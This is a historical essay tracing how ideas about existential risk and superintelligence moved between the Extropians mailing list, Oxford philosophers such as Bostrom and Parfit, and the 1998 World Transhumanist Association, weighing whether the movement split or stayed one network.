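Good's main paper on the subject was *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, and he proposed a theory of how the brain represents memory and meaning.

List members could learn this paper's central argument without finding the paper, because Vinge quoted the key passage at length in his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, including Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Hanson also knew of Good, and invited him to comment in a 1998 debate he organised on Vinge's ideas, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and 31 others, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

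Bostrom seems to have come to the subject through more recent writers. In April 1997, as a doctoral student, he wrote *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997), an essay which proposed that philosophers should try to predict the future and described the philosophy of superintelligence as a discipline that nobody had yet founded. He cited Moravec, Drexler, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and others on the prospect of superintelligence, but Good is not in his references.

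Moravec and Drexler were both on More's reading list for Extropians, so Bostrom's reading on this subject was much like an Extropian's, though he could have found the books in a library. He also revised the essay in October 1997 and September 1998, so any given reference may have been added after the first version. By 2005 he credited Good with the first clear statement of the idea. He quoted the passage that Vinge had used, but ended the quotation just before the condition about control.

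The argument from separate sources is much weaker for Yudkowsky than for Bostrom, because it is unclear when Yudkowsky first cited Good, Parfit or Leslie. In November 1996 he suggested that list members write a pamphlet introducing the singularity to newcomers, and Finney replied that Vinge had invented the term in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky was plainly enthusiastic about the singularity before he read this reply, and he may already have known where the word came from.

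### Why extinction would be so bad

The moral argument is older than any of the technology. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that a utilitarian could imagine no worse crime than letting humanity die out. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the study of existential risk, also credit him with first stating the reason. If what matters is the total amount of well-being, a world with more happy people in it is better, and extinction prevents all the happy lives that would have followed. (This is the same Torres who coined "TESCREAL".)

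Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Killing everyone would have added only about 48 million deaths in 1984, but those people could otherwise have rebuilt civilisation. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, so a war that killed everyone might prevent almost all of human history.

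The astronomer Carl Sagan did a similar calculation in the 1980s, estimating that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity survived for ten million years. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* has the same structure with far larger numbers, so the ideas of valuing future generations and counting them did not have to come from the lists.

Jonathan Glover's *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984) is about enhancing people rather than keeping them alive. Glover discussed genetic engineering and technologies that would make people more transparent to one another. He concluded that people need to preserve only those aspects of human nature that contribute to things such as relationships and self-development. The book is relevant to the Oxford circle because, according to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a chapter on FHI's history, the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human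 enhancement in its early years.

Bostrom later placed Parfit's and Glover's books in a section on how academia had "picked up the ball" and begun to analyse transhumanist subjects. But both books came out four years before the first issue of *Extropy*, so neither philosopher could have taken the subject from the Extropians.

Bostrom knew Parfit's work by 1997. His essay from that year cites *Reasons and Persons* on personal identity, in discussing whether someone would survive uploading. He also cited lectures that Parfit gave in London in March 1997, and he thanked Parfit for discussion or comments. This does not prove that he had absorbed Parfit's argument about extinction by then, but he learned of Parfit through philosophy rather than the list.

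In the same acknowledgements, Bostrom thanked 23 people, including Parfit, John Leslie and the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, as well as Hanson, Sandberg, Hal Finney and Wei Dai from the Extropians list. He was trying out the same ideas on philosophers and transhumanists at the same time. In early 2006, he and Sandberg were both lodging with Parfit in Oxford.

### John Leslie and the doomsday argument

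John Leslie's work is the clearest example of philosophy reaching the list. His *The End of the World* (1996) surveyed possible causes of human extinction, from diseases to physics experiments. He also defended the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter had devised in the early 1980s.

Bostrom explained the argument to the list with two urns in *The Doomsday argument* (Bostrom, 1997). One urn holds ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you do not know which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in 1,000,000 from the large one. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the left urn is the small one:

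(1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999

The same reasoning applies if people, numbered in order of birth, take the place of the balls. Your number is about 60 billion. If you start out thinking it equally likely that 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, your number makes the smaller total a thousand times more likely than the larger one. If the smaller total is right, humanity is much closer to its end than to its beginning.

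The conclusion depends on how likely doom seemed at the start. If the starting odds of doom were one in a million, a thousandfold increase would raise them only to about one in a thousand. In a later message, Bostrom noted that people could therefore improve their prospects by making particular disasters less likely, such as nuclear war or "grey goo", in which self-copying nanomachines destroy the biosphere. But he was not sure that even a very low starting risk would be enough.

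British academics could read about Leslie's argument before the list discussed it in November 1996. In May 1996, Times Higher Education's *Reasons to be fearful* reported his suspicion that humanity might have used up two of its allotted three minutes, and told readers about an online discussion with him that cost $25 to join.

On 14 November 1996, Finney asked the list's members what they thought of the argument. He explained in *Midpoint of history?* (Finney, 1996) that he had seen it mentioned in an essay by Hanson and had not read the original. A week later, Bostrom drew on Leslie's book to answer one of Finney's objections and said he was writing a critique of the argument. By 5 December, Finney had his own copy of the book.

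The two men therefore came to Leslie differently. Finney learned of the argument from another list member's essay and pursued it in the discussion that followed, so the list helped bring an academic idea to him. Bostrom had probably found it already, since a week is very little time to get a book, read it and start writing a reply. He had moved to a philosophy of science department that year. According to the London Review of Books' *Apocalypse not just now*, Leslie had noticed that the argument convinced philosophers of science and cosmologists more often than their colleagues. Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, is dated 1996 on his website, although he dated it 1997 elsewhere.

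After that, Bostrom pressed the subject on the other members. In July 1997 he told them that the argument might refute the core of the transhumanist world view, and in August 1998 he wrote that "every self-respecting transhumanist" should have an opinion on it. This is the best single piece of evidence for the meeting-place view, because Bostrom brought a problem from academic philosophy to the list and argued about it there.

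Hanson spent a day rereading Leslie's book and Bostrom's paper, and objected that even a valid version of the doomsday argument predicted change, not necessarily doom. He developed his criticisms in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (Hanson, 1998) and found the argument unpersuasive.

Hanson made his own argument about extinction in the essay that Finney had been reading. The visible universe may contain 10^20 habitable planets, yet nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation spreading through space. At least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely unlikely, an obstacle Hanson called the "Great Filter". Humanity may have been lucky enough to pass it already, but if it lies ahead, almost every civilisation at humanity's stage fails. In his 1997 essay, Bostrom called Hanson's treatment excellent, discussed it at length and wrote that an answer to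 the puzzle would directly affect estimates of humanity's chances over the next hundred years. At least one of Bostrom's main arguments about extinction therefore came from a fellow list member.

### Martin Rees and the longer history of extinction

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, came to the subject from the physical sciences. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he considered dangers from artificial intelligence, biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics, and gave civilisation about a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres think this figure has little scientific value but credit the book with drawing attention to the subject.

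Rees belongs among the scientists who had warned about catastrophe since the Second World War. Physicists from the atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that nuclear war might end the human race. Many of these scientists wanted a world government, or at least much more state control over how people used science. The Extropians of the mid-1990s wanted nearly the opposite. Rees's book shows that someone could arrive at a list of dangers similar to Bostrom's from a different starting point. It came out a year after Bostrom's paper on existential risks, so it cannot have been a source for that paper.

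Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, goes back much further. In his account, summarised in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, people could not think clearly about human extinction until they gave up several older beliefs. Fossils showed that species could disappear for good. Astronomers stopped assuming that other planets were full of intelligent beings who would carry on if humanity died. Mathematicians learned to assign probabilities to events that had never happened. Moynihan also distinguishes extinction from religious apocalypse, in which a god ends the world for a reason and some form of life usually continues elsewhere.

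The timeline that accompanies this summary has no entry for the mailing lists between Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and Bostrom's definition of existential risk. This is only weak evidence that the lists mattered little, because a history covering more than two thousand years has to leave out most of how particular people learned of an idea. Moynihan also worked with FHI, and a long line of philosophers and scientists is a more respectable ancestry for an Oxford institute than an email list.

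Beard and Torres know about Leslie and Rees but still date the field from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), whose outlook they call explicitly transhumanist. They do so because Bostrom also counted it as a disaster if humanity survived but never developed into something more than human. Neither Sidgwick's argument nor Parfit's comparison of wars includes that condition. It makes an Extropian hope part of the definition of disaster, and its source is hard to explain if the lists were only a meeting place.

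### Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Peter Singer

Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, started from an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin a coat to save a child drowning in a pond. Singer argued that they should be just as willing to give the price of the coat to save a child far away. According to Ough, reading this changed Ord's life. Ord looked for the charities that did the most good for each pound, found that these fought neglected diseases in poor countries, and pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance.

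In 2009 someone introduced Ord to Will Crouch, now William MacAskill, a graduate student with similar ideas. They met for coffee in a graveyard and talked for five hours. MacAskill then helped Ord found Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective charities. These events can be explained without any transhumanist involvement.

The later interest in extinction could also have grown from Singer's ethics. If a child's physical distance from the donor makes no moral difference, it is easy to argue that distance in time makes none either. Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage wrote that the worst thing about human extinction would be the absence of future generations. Beard and Torres accept that effective altruism began with no commitment to transhumanism.

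But Ord already knew Bostrom. In 2006, three years before Ord met MacAskill and about five before effective altruism had its name, the two published "The Reversal Test" in the journal *Ethics*. "The Reversal Test" defended a central transhumanist aim, raising human intelligence. Bostrom and Ord proposed asking people who object to this whether lowering intelligence would be an improvement. Someone who opposes both changes must explain why the present level is the best one, and if they cannot, they may be biased in favour of the way things are. Ord was also one of the first researchers Bostrom chose for FHI.

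This seriously weakens the claim that effective altruists came to existential risk independently. One of the movement's founders had worked with Bostrom before the movement existed, and he hardly needed to extend Singer's argument by himself when a colleague had already published on extinction. The claim about global poverty is almost unaffected, because Singer's argument explains why Ord gave his money to people with neglected diseases, and a paper on enhancing intelligence does not. The paper also makes little difference to the case of MacAskill, who was not involved in it. Ord and Bostrom were both philosophers at Oxford by then, so their collaboration is no evidence that Ord had ever read the lists. If Extropian ideas reached him, they probably did so through Bostrom.

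## The view that one movement divided: the World Transhumanist Association of 1998

On the split view, the transhumanists of the mid-1990s formed one movement, which later divided into branches with different politics and aims. The main evidence is the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), now called Humanity+, which Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded in early 1998. In the simplest version of this view, the Extropians were Californian libertarians who trusted technology, and the WTA attracted Europeans and academics who worried about it. Bostrom's institute at Oxford would then descend from the WTA, and the Bay Area circle from the Extropians.

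The founding of the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 would show that one movement divided only if it separated people who had worked together, and did so because of a disagreement about aims. A new organisation alone is not enough to prove a division, because people often start new groups without leaving the old ones.

### The announcement and the first year

On 2 February, Bostrom (1998) told the Extropians list about the association in *Announcement*, which he signed from his philosophy department at the London School of Economics. He wrote that the WTA aimed at "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". It would promote research, hold conferences, publish the *Journal of Transhumanism* and help journalists cover the subject. It would also make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of technologies for overcoming biological limits. Membership was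 free, but Bostrom mainly wanted people who would do some work, such as designing a logo or running part of the website.

The message does not read like a break with the Extropians. Bostrom did not criticise them or mention libertarianism, and he addressed the list's readers as part of "the transhumanist community". But someone founding a rival group might be just as polite while recruiting from the old one. In his 2005 history, Bostrom explained his reasons more fully, writing that the WTA was for transhumanists "across the political spectrum" and that it aimed at a more mature and academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. He was writing seven years later, as a founder explaining why his organisation had been necessary.

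The association had 120 members at the end of May 1998 and 275 by October. Joining was free, so these figures measure interest rather than commitment. In October, *WTA Update 2* (Bostrom 1998), which Pearce also signed, reported on TransVision98, a conference organised by the Dutch group Transcedo. Much of the discussion there was about what Europe could contribute to transhumanism. Aleph, the Swedish group that Sandberg had founded, was to organise the next conference in Stockholm.

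The same update shows how much the WTA relied on regulars of the Extropians list. Hanson wrote the journal's second paper, on what it would take for economic growth to become explosive, and Hal Finney had joined the editorial board. Bostrom and Pearce now wanted to reach outsiders, writing that "Transhumanism needs to become utterly mainstream." They planned a collection of transhumanist texts, preferably from a major university press, and a network to deal with the media. They also encouraged academic members to mention the word "transhumanism" to colleagues in the coffee room.

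By February 1999 the WTA had 466 members. In *WTA Update 3* (Bostrom, 1999), Bostrom advertised both the Stockholm conference and the Extropy Institute's next one in California, which he thought might be the biggest transhumanist conference yet. A group that had broken with the Extropians would have had little reason to promote their conference.

### Who wrote the Declaration

The WTA had two founding documents, a short Declaration and a long set of frequently asked questions (FAQ). On 27 March 1998 Bostrom posted a draft of the Declaration to the Extropians list and invited comments (*Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, Bostrom, 1998). Max More, Sandberg, Pearce and More's wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More, had already commented on it. Twelve days later Bostrom announced a version that "will have to do for now" (*Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom, 1998).

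The text that Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, reprinted has seven points:

1. Technology will radically change humanity. It may become possible to redesign features of human life such as ageing, suffering and confinement to the Earth.
2. Researchers should study these changes and their long-term consequences systematically.
3. People are more likely to benefit from new technology if they are generally open to it than if they try to ban it.
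4. People who wish to extend their mental and physical capacities have a moral right to do so.
5. Anyone planning for the future must allow for dramatic technological progress, which could go wrong in more than one way.
6. People need forums for rational debate, and a social order that can carry out responsible decisions.
7. Transhumanists seek the well-being of all beings that can feel, including animals and artificial intellects. They support no particular party or political platform.

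According to the fifth point, it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", but also "tragic if intelligent life went extinct because of some disaster or war" involving advanced technologies. The sentence about extinction was already in the March draft.

According to Humanity+, *The Transhumanist Declaration*, by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), had 22 authors, including the Extropian leaders More, Tom Morrow and Vita-More. The declaration treated extinction as a serious possibility, though its co-authors may have cared about that point to very different degrees. This fits poorly with any account in which the Extropians denied the danger and the WTA left them over it.

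The sentence is also vaguer than it first appears. It does not mention AI. The Declaration refers to artificial intellects only as minds whose limits people might overcome and whose well-being matters. The disaster the sentence describes is the extinction of "intelligent life", which would survive if machines replaced people and went on thinking.

Some people on the Extropian side were prepared to accept that outcome. Hughes quotes Hans Moravec, whom he describes as a member of the Extropians' board, on the social effects of advanced robots. Moravec thought these effects largely irrelevant because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". The fifth point is compatible with this view, but the seventh is harder to reconcile with it because it gives weight to the well-being of humans as well as machines.

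### The FAQ and an argument about the word "libertarian"

Bostrom wrote most of the FAQ, but he asked the Extropians list to help. In July 1998 he posted a set of questions and proposed that members' replies become "common intellectual property" for anyone to cut and paste (*FAQ*, Bostrom, 1998). He presented the result to the list on 20 February 1999 (*The FAQ is completed!*, Bostrom, 1999). It had more than 15,000 words and at least 50 contributors. He gave special thanks to Sandberg, who had written some of the answers, and to Kathryn Aegis, an American feminist and disability rights activist.

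The tone was more conciliatory than the Extropians list was known for. Bostrom told members that many of the questions were really objections, and that some of these pointed to real problems. He said transhumanists should accept such objections rather than try to talk their way out of them, and they would then have "one vulnerable spot less in future encounters". This advice was both an intellectual standard and a debating tactic, so it is hard to use as evidence for or against Gleiberman's reading of the turn to safety as strategy.

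Vita-More objected to the FAQ the same day. Bostrom had written that Extropians aligned with libertarians on many economic and social issues. She replied that she was an Extropian and sat on the Extropy Institute's advisory council but was not a libertarian. She also wanted the FAQ to recognise that More had originally defined transhumanism. Bostrom offered to substitute a line from the Extropians' own FAQ, which called them "close kin to the libertarians". He conceded less on the definition, writing that Julian Huxley had coined the word and that no one person had originated the idea.

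Both sides gave way in the end. The passage that Hughes later quoted from the 1999 FAQ describes the Extropians as opposing authoritarian control and favouring the rule of law and decentralised power, without mentioning libertarians. This is very close to More's wording in his revised principles. In his 2005 history, Bostrom credited More with the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The two sides argued over status and reputation while editing a document together.

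Later accounts disagree about whose document the *Transhumanist FAQ* was. Bostrom presented it in 1999 as the WTA's own. A history attached to a later edition lists the Extropy Institute as a source for the first version and says that the WTA adopted the FAQ in 2001.

### How far the politics differed

The WTA was much less libertarian on paper. In the FAQ, Bostrom and his contributors considered the possibility that only the rich could afford to make themselves or their children more intelligent. They opposed banning such enhancement, and thought a society that found the resulting inequality unacceptable would be wiser to redistribute wealth through taxes and free services, which might include genetic enhancement. They also thought that peace, international cooperation and respect for human rights would make people less likely to use dangerous technologies irresponsibly or in war.

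The passage on inequality is more guarded than the "startling acknowledgement" Hughes called it. The contributors said only that redistributing wealth was better than banning a technology, not that societies should redistribute it. Hughes also took the Declaration's sixth point as support for democratic control of technology, but its phrase "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented" would fit many systems of government. He was the WTA's secretary by 2003 and wanted to move the association to the left, so he had reason to find his own politics in its founding texts.

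The Extropians' politics were changing too. More announced less libertarian principles in the autumn of 1998, some months after the WTA began. Hughes, who misdates the change to 2000, thinks More was responding to criticism and to the growing number of non-libertarians on the list. If Hughes is right about More's motives, the existence of the WTA may have drawn the two organisations closer.

Members changed less than the principles did. In a poll of the Extropians list in early 2002, 56 per cent of respondents described themselves as libertarians or anarchists, and another 15 per cent held other political views that mostly favoured a minimal state. More than a quarter fit neither group, even though the list supposedly represented the libertarian branch. In the WTA, no political view had a comparable majority. Sandberg had predicted something like this in 1994, when he wrote that transhumanism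 had no natural place in politics and that people attached it to whatever views they already held.

### Pearce's programme and Hughes's

Pearce, a utilitarian, wanted people to use biotechnology to end all pain and misery. The revised edition of *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) summarised his programme. In the short run, better drugs could improve people's moods. In the long run, Pearce proposed to rewrite the genomes of all vertebrates and redesign ecosystems, so that wild animals would no longer suffer either. Future beings would still have better and worse moments, but all of them would be "gradients of bliss".

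This is a much larger task than individual self-improvement. Wild animals cannot consent to a new genome as an adult can to a drug, and no one person could redesign an ecosystem. Hughes suspected Pearce's influence in the Declaration's concern for all sentient beings. The drafts give this some support, because in place of that passage the March version had only a statement in favour of "scientific humanism". However, Pearce had also commented on the March version, and 21 other people contributed to the final text.

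Hughes wanted a democratic transhumanism that could win broad public support, because opponents of human enhancement were gaining influence in the United States. By 2002, President George W. Bush had put one of them, Leon Kass, in charge of his bioethics council. Many people feared that new technologies would be unsafe, or that only the rich would get them. Hughes thought libertarian transhumanists had no good answer to these fears because they cared only about individual liberty. Bostrom later summarised Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) as arguing that governments should regulate new technologies for safety and make sure that everyone can benefit from them, while people keep the right to control their own bodies.

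Neither Pearce's programme nor Hughes's was mainly about AI. Pearce had a moral goal that would take centuries, if it is possible at all, while Hughes wanted laws and subsidies. The WTA also welcomed libertarians. Its members therefore had little in common beyond what they shared with the Extropians, which makes it hard to call the WTA a separate branch of the movement.

### How worrying about extinction leads towards government

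Hughes drew a sharp contrast over risk. He wrote that the WTA's founders wanted public policy to prevent catastrophes, whereas Extropians generally dismissed the possibility or trusted markets to deal with it. He said members of the Extropians' list treated such dangers as easy to fix or worth accepting for the rewards. That description doesn't fit everyone there. Bostrom and Hanson both argued about human extinction on the list in the late 1990s, and Bostrom kept returning to the subject, which shows that he thought its readers might listen.

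A better reason to connect the two organisations' attitudes to risk with their politics comes from the 2003 FAQ, in which Bostrom called the reduction of existential risk a "global public good". If one country or company pays to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, all the others are saved as well. Each can therefore hope that somebody else will pay, and too little gets done. A market does not solve this, because nobody can charge the people who benefit. Bostrom also argued that nobody could learn from an extinction and do better next time.

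*Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) shows how far Bostrom's politics differed from More's. In the early 1990s More rejected all formal political organisations, even libertarian parties. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the need to prevent humanity's destruction could override a nation's sovereignty. He wanted international bodies to oversee markets and states when the danger was great enough, but he did not want to abolish either.

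So a transhumanist who came to take extinction seriously had a reason to become less libertarian, whatever organisation he belonged to. This is the strongest part of the split view, because it explains why a difference about technology might turn into a difference about politics without assuming that Europeans and Californians had different temperaments. But the fullest statements of the argument come from 2002 and 2003. In 1998 the WTA's announcement had one phrase about risks, and its Declaration had one sentence about extinction.

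By 2003 the subject took up several pages of the FAQ. Bostrom wrote there that it would be "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 20 per cent. He thought a superintelligence with the wrong goals could cause extinction, and that one built to serve a small group could ruin humanity's future without killing everybody. He proposed slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. He counted superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could help people survive nanotechnology. Even the WTA document with the strongest warnings supported building superintelligence, provided that its values were friendly to humans.

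*The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* doubts that transhumanists can study dangers with an open mind, because anyone who found that the dangers outweighed the benefits would seem to be abandoning transhumanism. The Declaration is vulnerable to this criticism because its second point calls for research into the consequences of new technology, while its third already states that openness works better than prohibition. The criticism also applies to More, the founder of the Extropy Institute. In 2013, fifteen years after the supposed split, he was still defining transhumanism partly as the study of the "potential dangers" of new technologies, in the same words that Bostrom had printed in the WTA's 2003 FAQ. More may have written some of that definition himself, since Bostrom credited him and Aegis with contributing most to the version in the first edition.

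### How historians draw the divisions

Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, has done most to distinguish the kinds of transhumanism by their ideas. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, she describes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the future. The libertarian vision is of revolutionary change, and the liberal one is of gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement. "Conservative" here refers to reducing existential risk in order to preserve intelligence and civilisation over the long term, not to right-wing politics.

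Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, sorts transhumanists by what they expect to drive history. Some rely on individuals free to remake themselves with technology, and some on the market, which puts scattered knowledge to use. Others would add up everyone's long-term interests and choose rationally. She calls all these ideas "liberal" and places them within the attempts to renew liberalism after the Second World War.

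These categories describe real differences, but they don't divide people neatly. Bostrom defended people's freedom to choose enhancements and also gave priority to existential risk, so he belongs in at least two of them. Bell and Taillandier also find that Bostrom and More had much in common, including a wish to escape the irrationality of politics and great confidence in experts. They describe the WTA's founders as "a group of Extropians".

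*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* goes further and calls transhumanism "distinctly schismatic", partly because Bostrom contradicts some of More's central beliefs. The term fairly describes their ideas, but people usually stop worshipping together after a church schism, and Bostrom and More kept working together after 1998.

Beard and Torres divide the later study of existential risk into three "waves" with different definitions, values and methods. The first, which began with Bostrom's 2002 paper, was transhumanist and utilitarian. The second came with effective altruism after 2009 and made longtermism its ethical basis. In the third, researchers have paid more attention to how global systems such as food supply and climate interact, and less to ethics.

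Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not "cohesive social groups or schools of thought". Many researchers moved between them without noticing much change in their own thinking, and the later waves did not replace the earlier ones. This warning is hard to reconcile with Torres's description, a year earlier, of the TESCREAL ideologies as a single entity. It also counts against the view that the movement split. Beard and Torres discuss Bostrom and Yudkowsky together in the first wave, so the division between More's optimism and Bostrom's caution does not separate Oxford from the Bay Area.

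### What the shared authors and readers imply

The WTA and the Extropy Institute seem to have had more people in common as time went on, which is evidence against the view that the WTA divided the movement. Hughes reports a "tense initial reception" from the Extropians, but by early 2002 the Extropy Institute had formally affiliated with the WTA, along with a dozen other groups. At that time the WTA had 1,500 basic members and an elected board chaired by Bostrom.

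The overlap in names shows that the contributors were still willing to write together and to let others speak for transhumanism as a whole, but it does not prove that they had a common purpose. A contributor to the FAQ might have sent in only one sentence, and Bostrom thanked people for questions and criticisms as well as for text. Documents that dozens of people can accept also tend to leave out whatever they disagree about.

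The founding of the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 looks more like a change of emphasis within one small group than a split. Some members wanted transhumanism to be respectable, politically open and more candid about danger, and they built an organisation for that. Most of them kept reading the Extropians list. In the 2003 FAQ, Bostrom used the term "salon transhumanism" for a network of people who like to spend long hours discussing these subjects by email or in person.

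### Europe and California, academics and activists

The geographical version of the story has some truth to it. Bostrom, Pearce and Sandberg all lived in Europe, and the first TransVision conferences had European organisers. One participant in a 1999 meeting of European transhumanists was pleased to find a socialist among the speakers, and thought the discussion was more refined than it often was on the Extropians list.

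Geography explains some of the difference in politics, but it does not predict who would help the WTA. More was British, while Aegis, who influenced the WTA's documents as much as almost anyone, was American. Hanson was at Berkeley when the WTA's journal published his paper, and the association eventually incorporated in Connecticut.

The division between academics and activists is just as unclear. The WTA wanted university recognition, but it also courted the press and organised local groups, and Hughes wanted it to win a mass following. The Extropy Institute invited well-known scientists to its conferences. In 2001 Vita-More, one of the supposedly anti-political Extropians, launched a political action group to defend new technologies against their critics.

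Hanson fits on both sides of the supposed division. In the 2003 FAQ, Bostrom listed Hanson and himself under "theoretical transhumanism", which uses tools such as economics and probability theory to study possible futures. He cited two of Hanson's works as examples, including a 1994 article on uploading from *Extropy* magazine. The academic approach that supposedly distinguished the WTA had therefore appeared in *Extropy* four years before the WTA existed.

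Yudkowsky was not one of the 22 people who wrote the Declaration, but he contributed to the first FAQ and helped edit the whole second edition. Bostrom listed him under singularitarianism, a category separate from both the Extropians' and Bostrom's own. The FAQ described singularitarianism as a concern with creating smarter-than-human intelligence and ensuring it had a sense of ethics.

Yudkowsky left for a smaller list in April 1999 because he wanted more action than the Extropians list produced. His departure had little to do with the issues that divided More from Bostrom. Two months earlier, Bostrom had similarly told WTA members in his third update that a central mailing list was good for theoretical discussion but not "an effective means of getting things done". Bostrom's remedy was to encourage local groups, which anyone could start, whereas Yudkowsky picked his members himself. The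 founding of the WTA does not explain their disagreement about whom they needed to recruit.

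## How close the participants were: who posted, who replied and who met

Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky were in the same conversation by September 1998. Their other contact is harder to trace, because the public archive of the Extropians list starts only in July 1996, about five years after the list began.

### What survives of the list

The public archive of the original list covers 1996 to 2003. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser gathered the messages from 1998 onwards from an old website that blocked search engines. Wei Dai then published a copy that search engines could index and included messages from 1996 and 1997. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* started with much the same material. Adrian Tymes, who had written to the original list, then told its builder about the archive of a successor list called extropy-chat. The tool now holds about 256,000 messages from about twenty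 years. Readers can follow a thread, see everything one person wrote, or browse a map that places messages on similar subjects close together.

The dates on messages can be wrong. *Extropians By Subject*, an index to 1,633 messages from about August 2000, gives dates ranging from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some computers had their clocks set wrongly.

Almost nothing posted to the list before July 1996 is public. On 16 June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, who knew the list's early history, told Yudkowsky why. The list had once been open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy its messages to anyone else. Newstrom said both that nobody had archived the early days and that the archives were not public, so it is unclear whether someone still has part of them. Yudkowsky, who had thought the list began in 1996, replied in mock fury that five years of writing by some of the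 world's most intelligent people belonged in future schoolbooks, and he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

Yudkowsky had subscribed for at least two and a half years by then and still did not know how old the list was. He had therefore probably not read its early discussions, though members who had joined earlier could have passed on ideas from them.

More told the list in July 1996 that its messages were now appearing in the archive, so anyone who wrote after that had been warned. Muehlhauser, however, thought that subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private.

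The Extropians list also competed with a separate transhumanist list. Mike Lorrey, a member of the Extropians, recalled that around 1994 outsiders could join the transhumanist list but not the Extropians one. In August 1996 a subscriber complained that two lists were too many. More replied, in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, that his own list had fewer nasty fights and that there was "zero chance" it would close and leave the subject to the other. The Extropians archive does not include what people said to each other on the other list.

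A few fragments of the closed years survive because someone copied them elsewhere. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, sent the Cypherpunks one of the list's weekly reports, which counted 24 messages from 21 people. That is about three messages a day, compared with more than fifty a day in August 2000. Only three people had written more than once, and More wrote 18 per cent of the text. The week was probably unusually quiet, since Wilson forwarded the report as a joke about how calm the list had become after one member left. Because fragments like this survived in the Cypherpunks' archive, they may also make the early Extropians look closer to the Cypherpunks than they were.

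### Lists of notable members

Popular accounts often convey the list's importance by naming its famous members. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces an encyclopaedia's list of eleven members, including Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky, WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, inventor Ray Kurzweil and AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Tabarrok also names Minsky among the prominent members. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes a mailing list of about 100 people who "together" developed a transhumanist worldview, and names Assange and Moravec among them.

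Assange posted to the list but disliked it, and he is a poor example of someone who built a worldview together with the other members. In February 2000 he asked whether there was a filtered version that left out the "area 51 debutantes", among other people. In November 2000, in *Approval Procedure*, he told More that he had given up on the list long ago and was reading another member's selection from it. Giulio Prisco, a long-time member, wrote in *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* (Turing Church) that Assange "lurked, and occasionally participated".

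Minsky's documented connection is with the conferences. He gave the main speech at the second conference in 1995 and sat on a panel with Hanson in 1997, according to the Extropy Institute's *Support our future*, a collection of its past programmes. In a September 2001 thread to which Lorrey also contributed, one member called the list a forum for people interested in the progress made by Kurzweil, Minsky, Drexler, Moravec and others. This suggests that members followed Minsky's work but did not correspond with him.

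The evidence about Kurzweil is similar. Molloy (2001), in *Kurzweil Predicts*, forwarded one of Kurzweil's essays to the list. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, told SL4 that he had spoken to Kurzweil several times and that Kurzweil never seemed to understand the idea of influencing the singularity. So the two men knew each other, but they may not have met through either list. Kurzweil and Minsky may still have subscribed to the Extropians list, since people who only read a list do not appear in its archive.

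LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists Assange, Kurzweil and Minsky as members of the Extropy Institute itself. Subscribing to the list did not make anyone a member. More's rules of November 2000 required non-members who wanted to post to give their real name and a telephone number, while the institute already had its members' contact details.

These lists of names are not simply a product of hindsight, because in 2000 Goertzel was already naming Minsky, Drexler and Kurzweil as figures behind the movement. The lists show whom the Extropians admired, but they are misleading as evidence of a network because they put people who argued with one another alongside people whose books the others had read.

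### How much the later founders wrote

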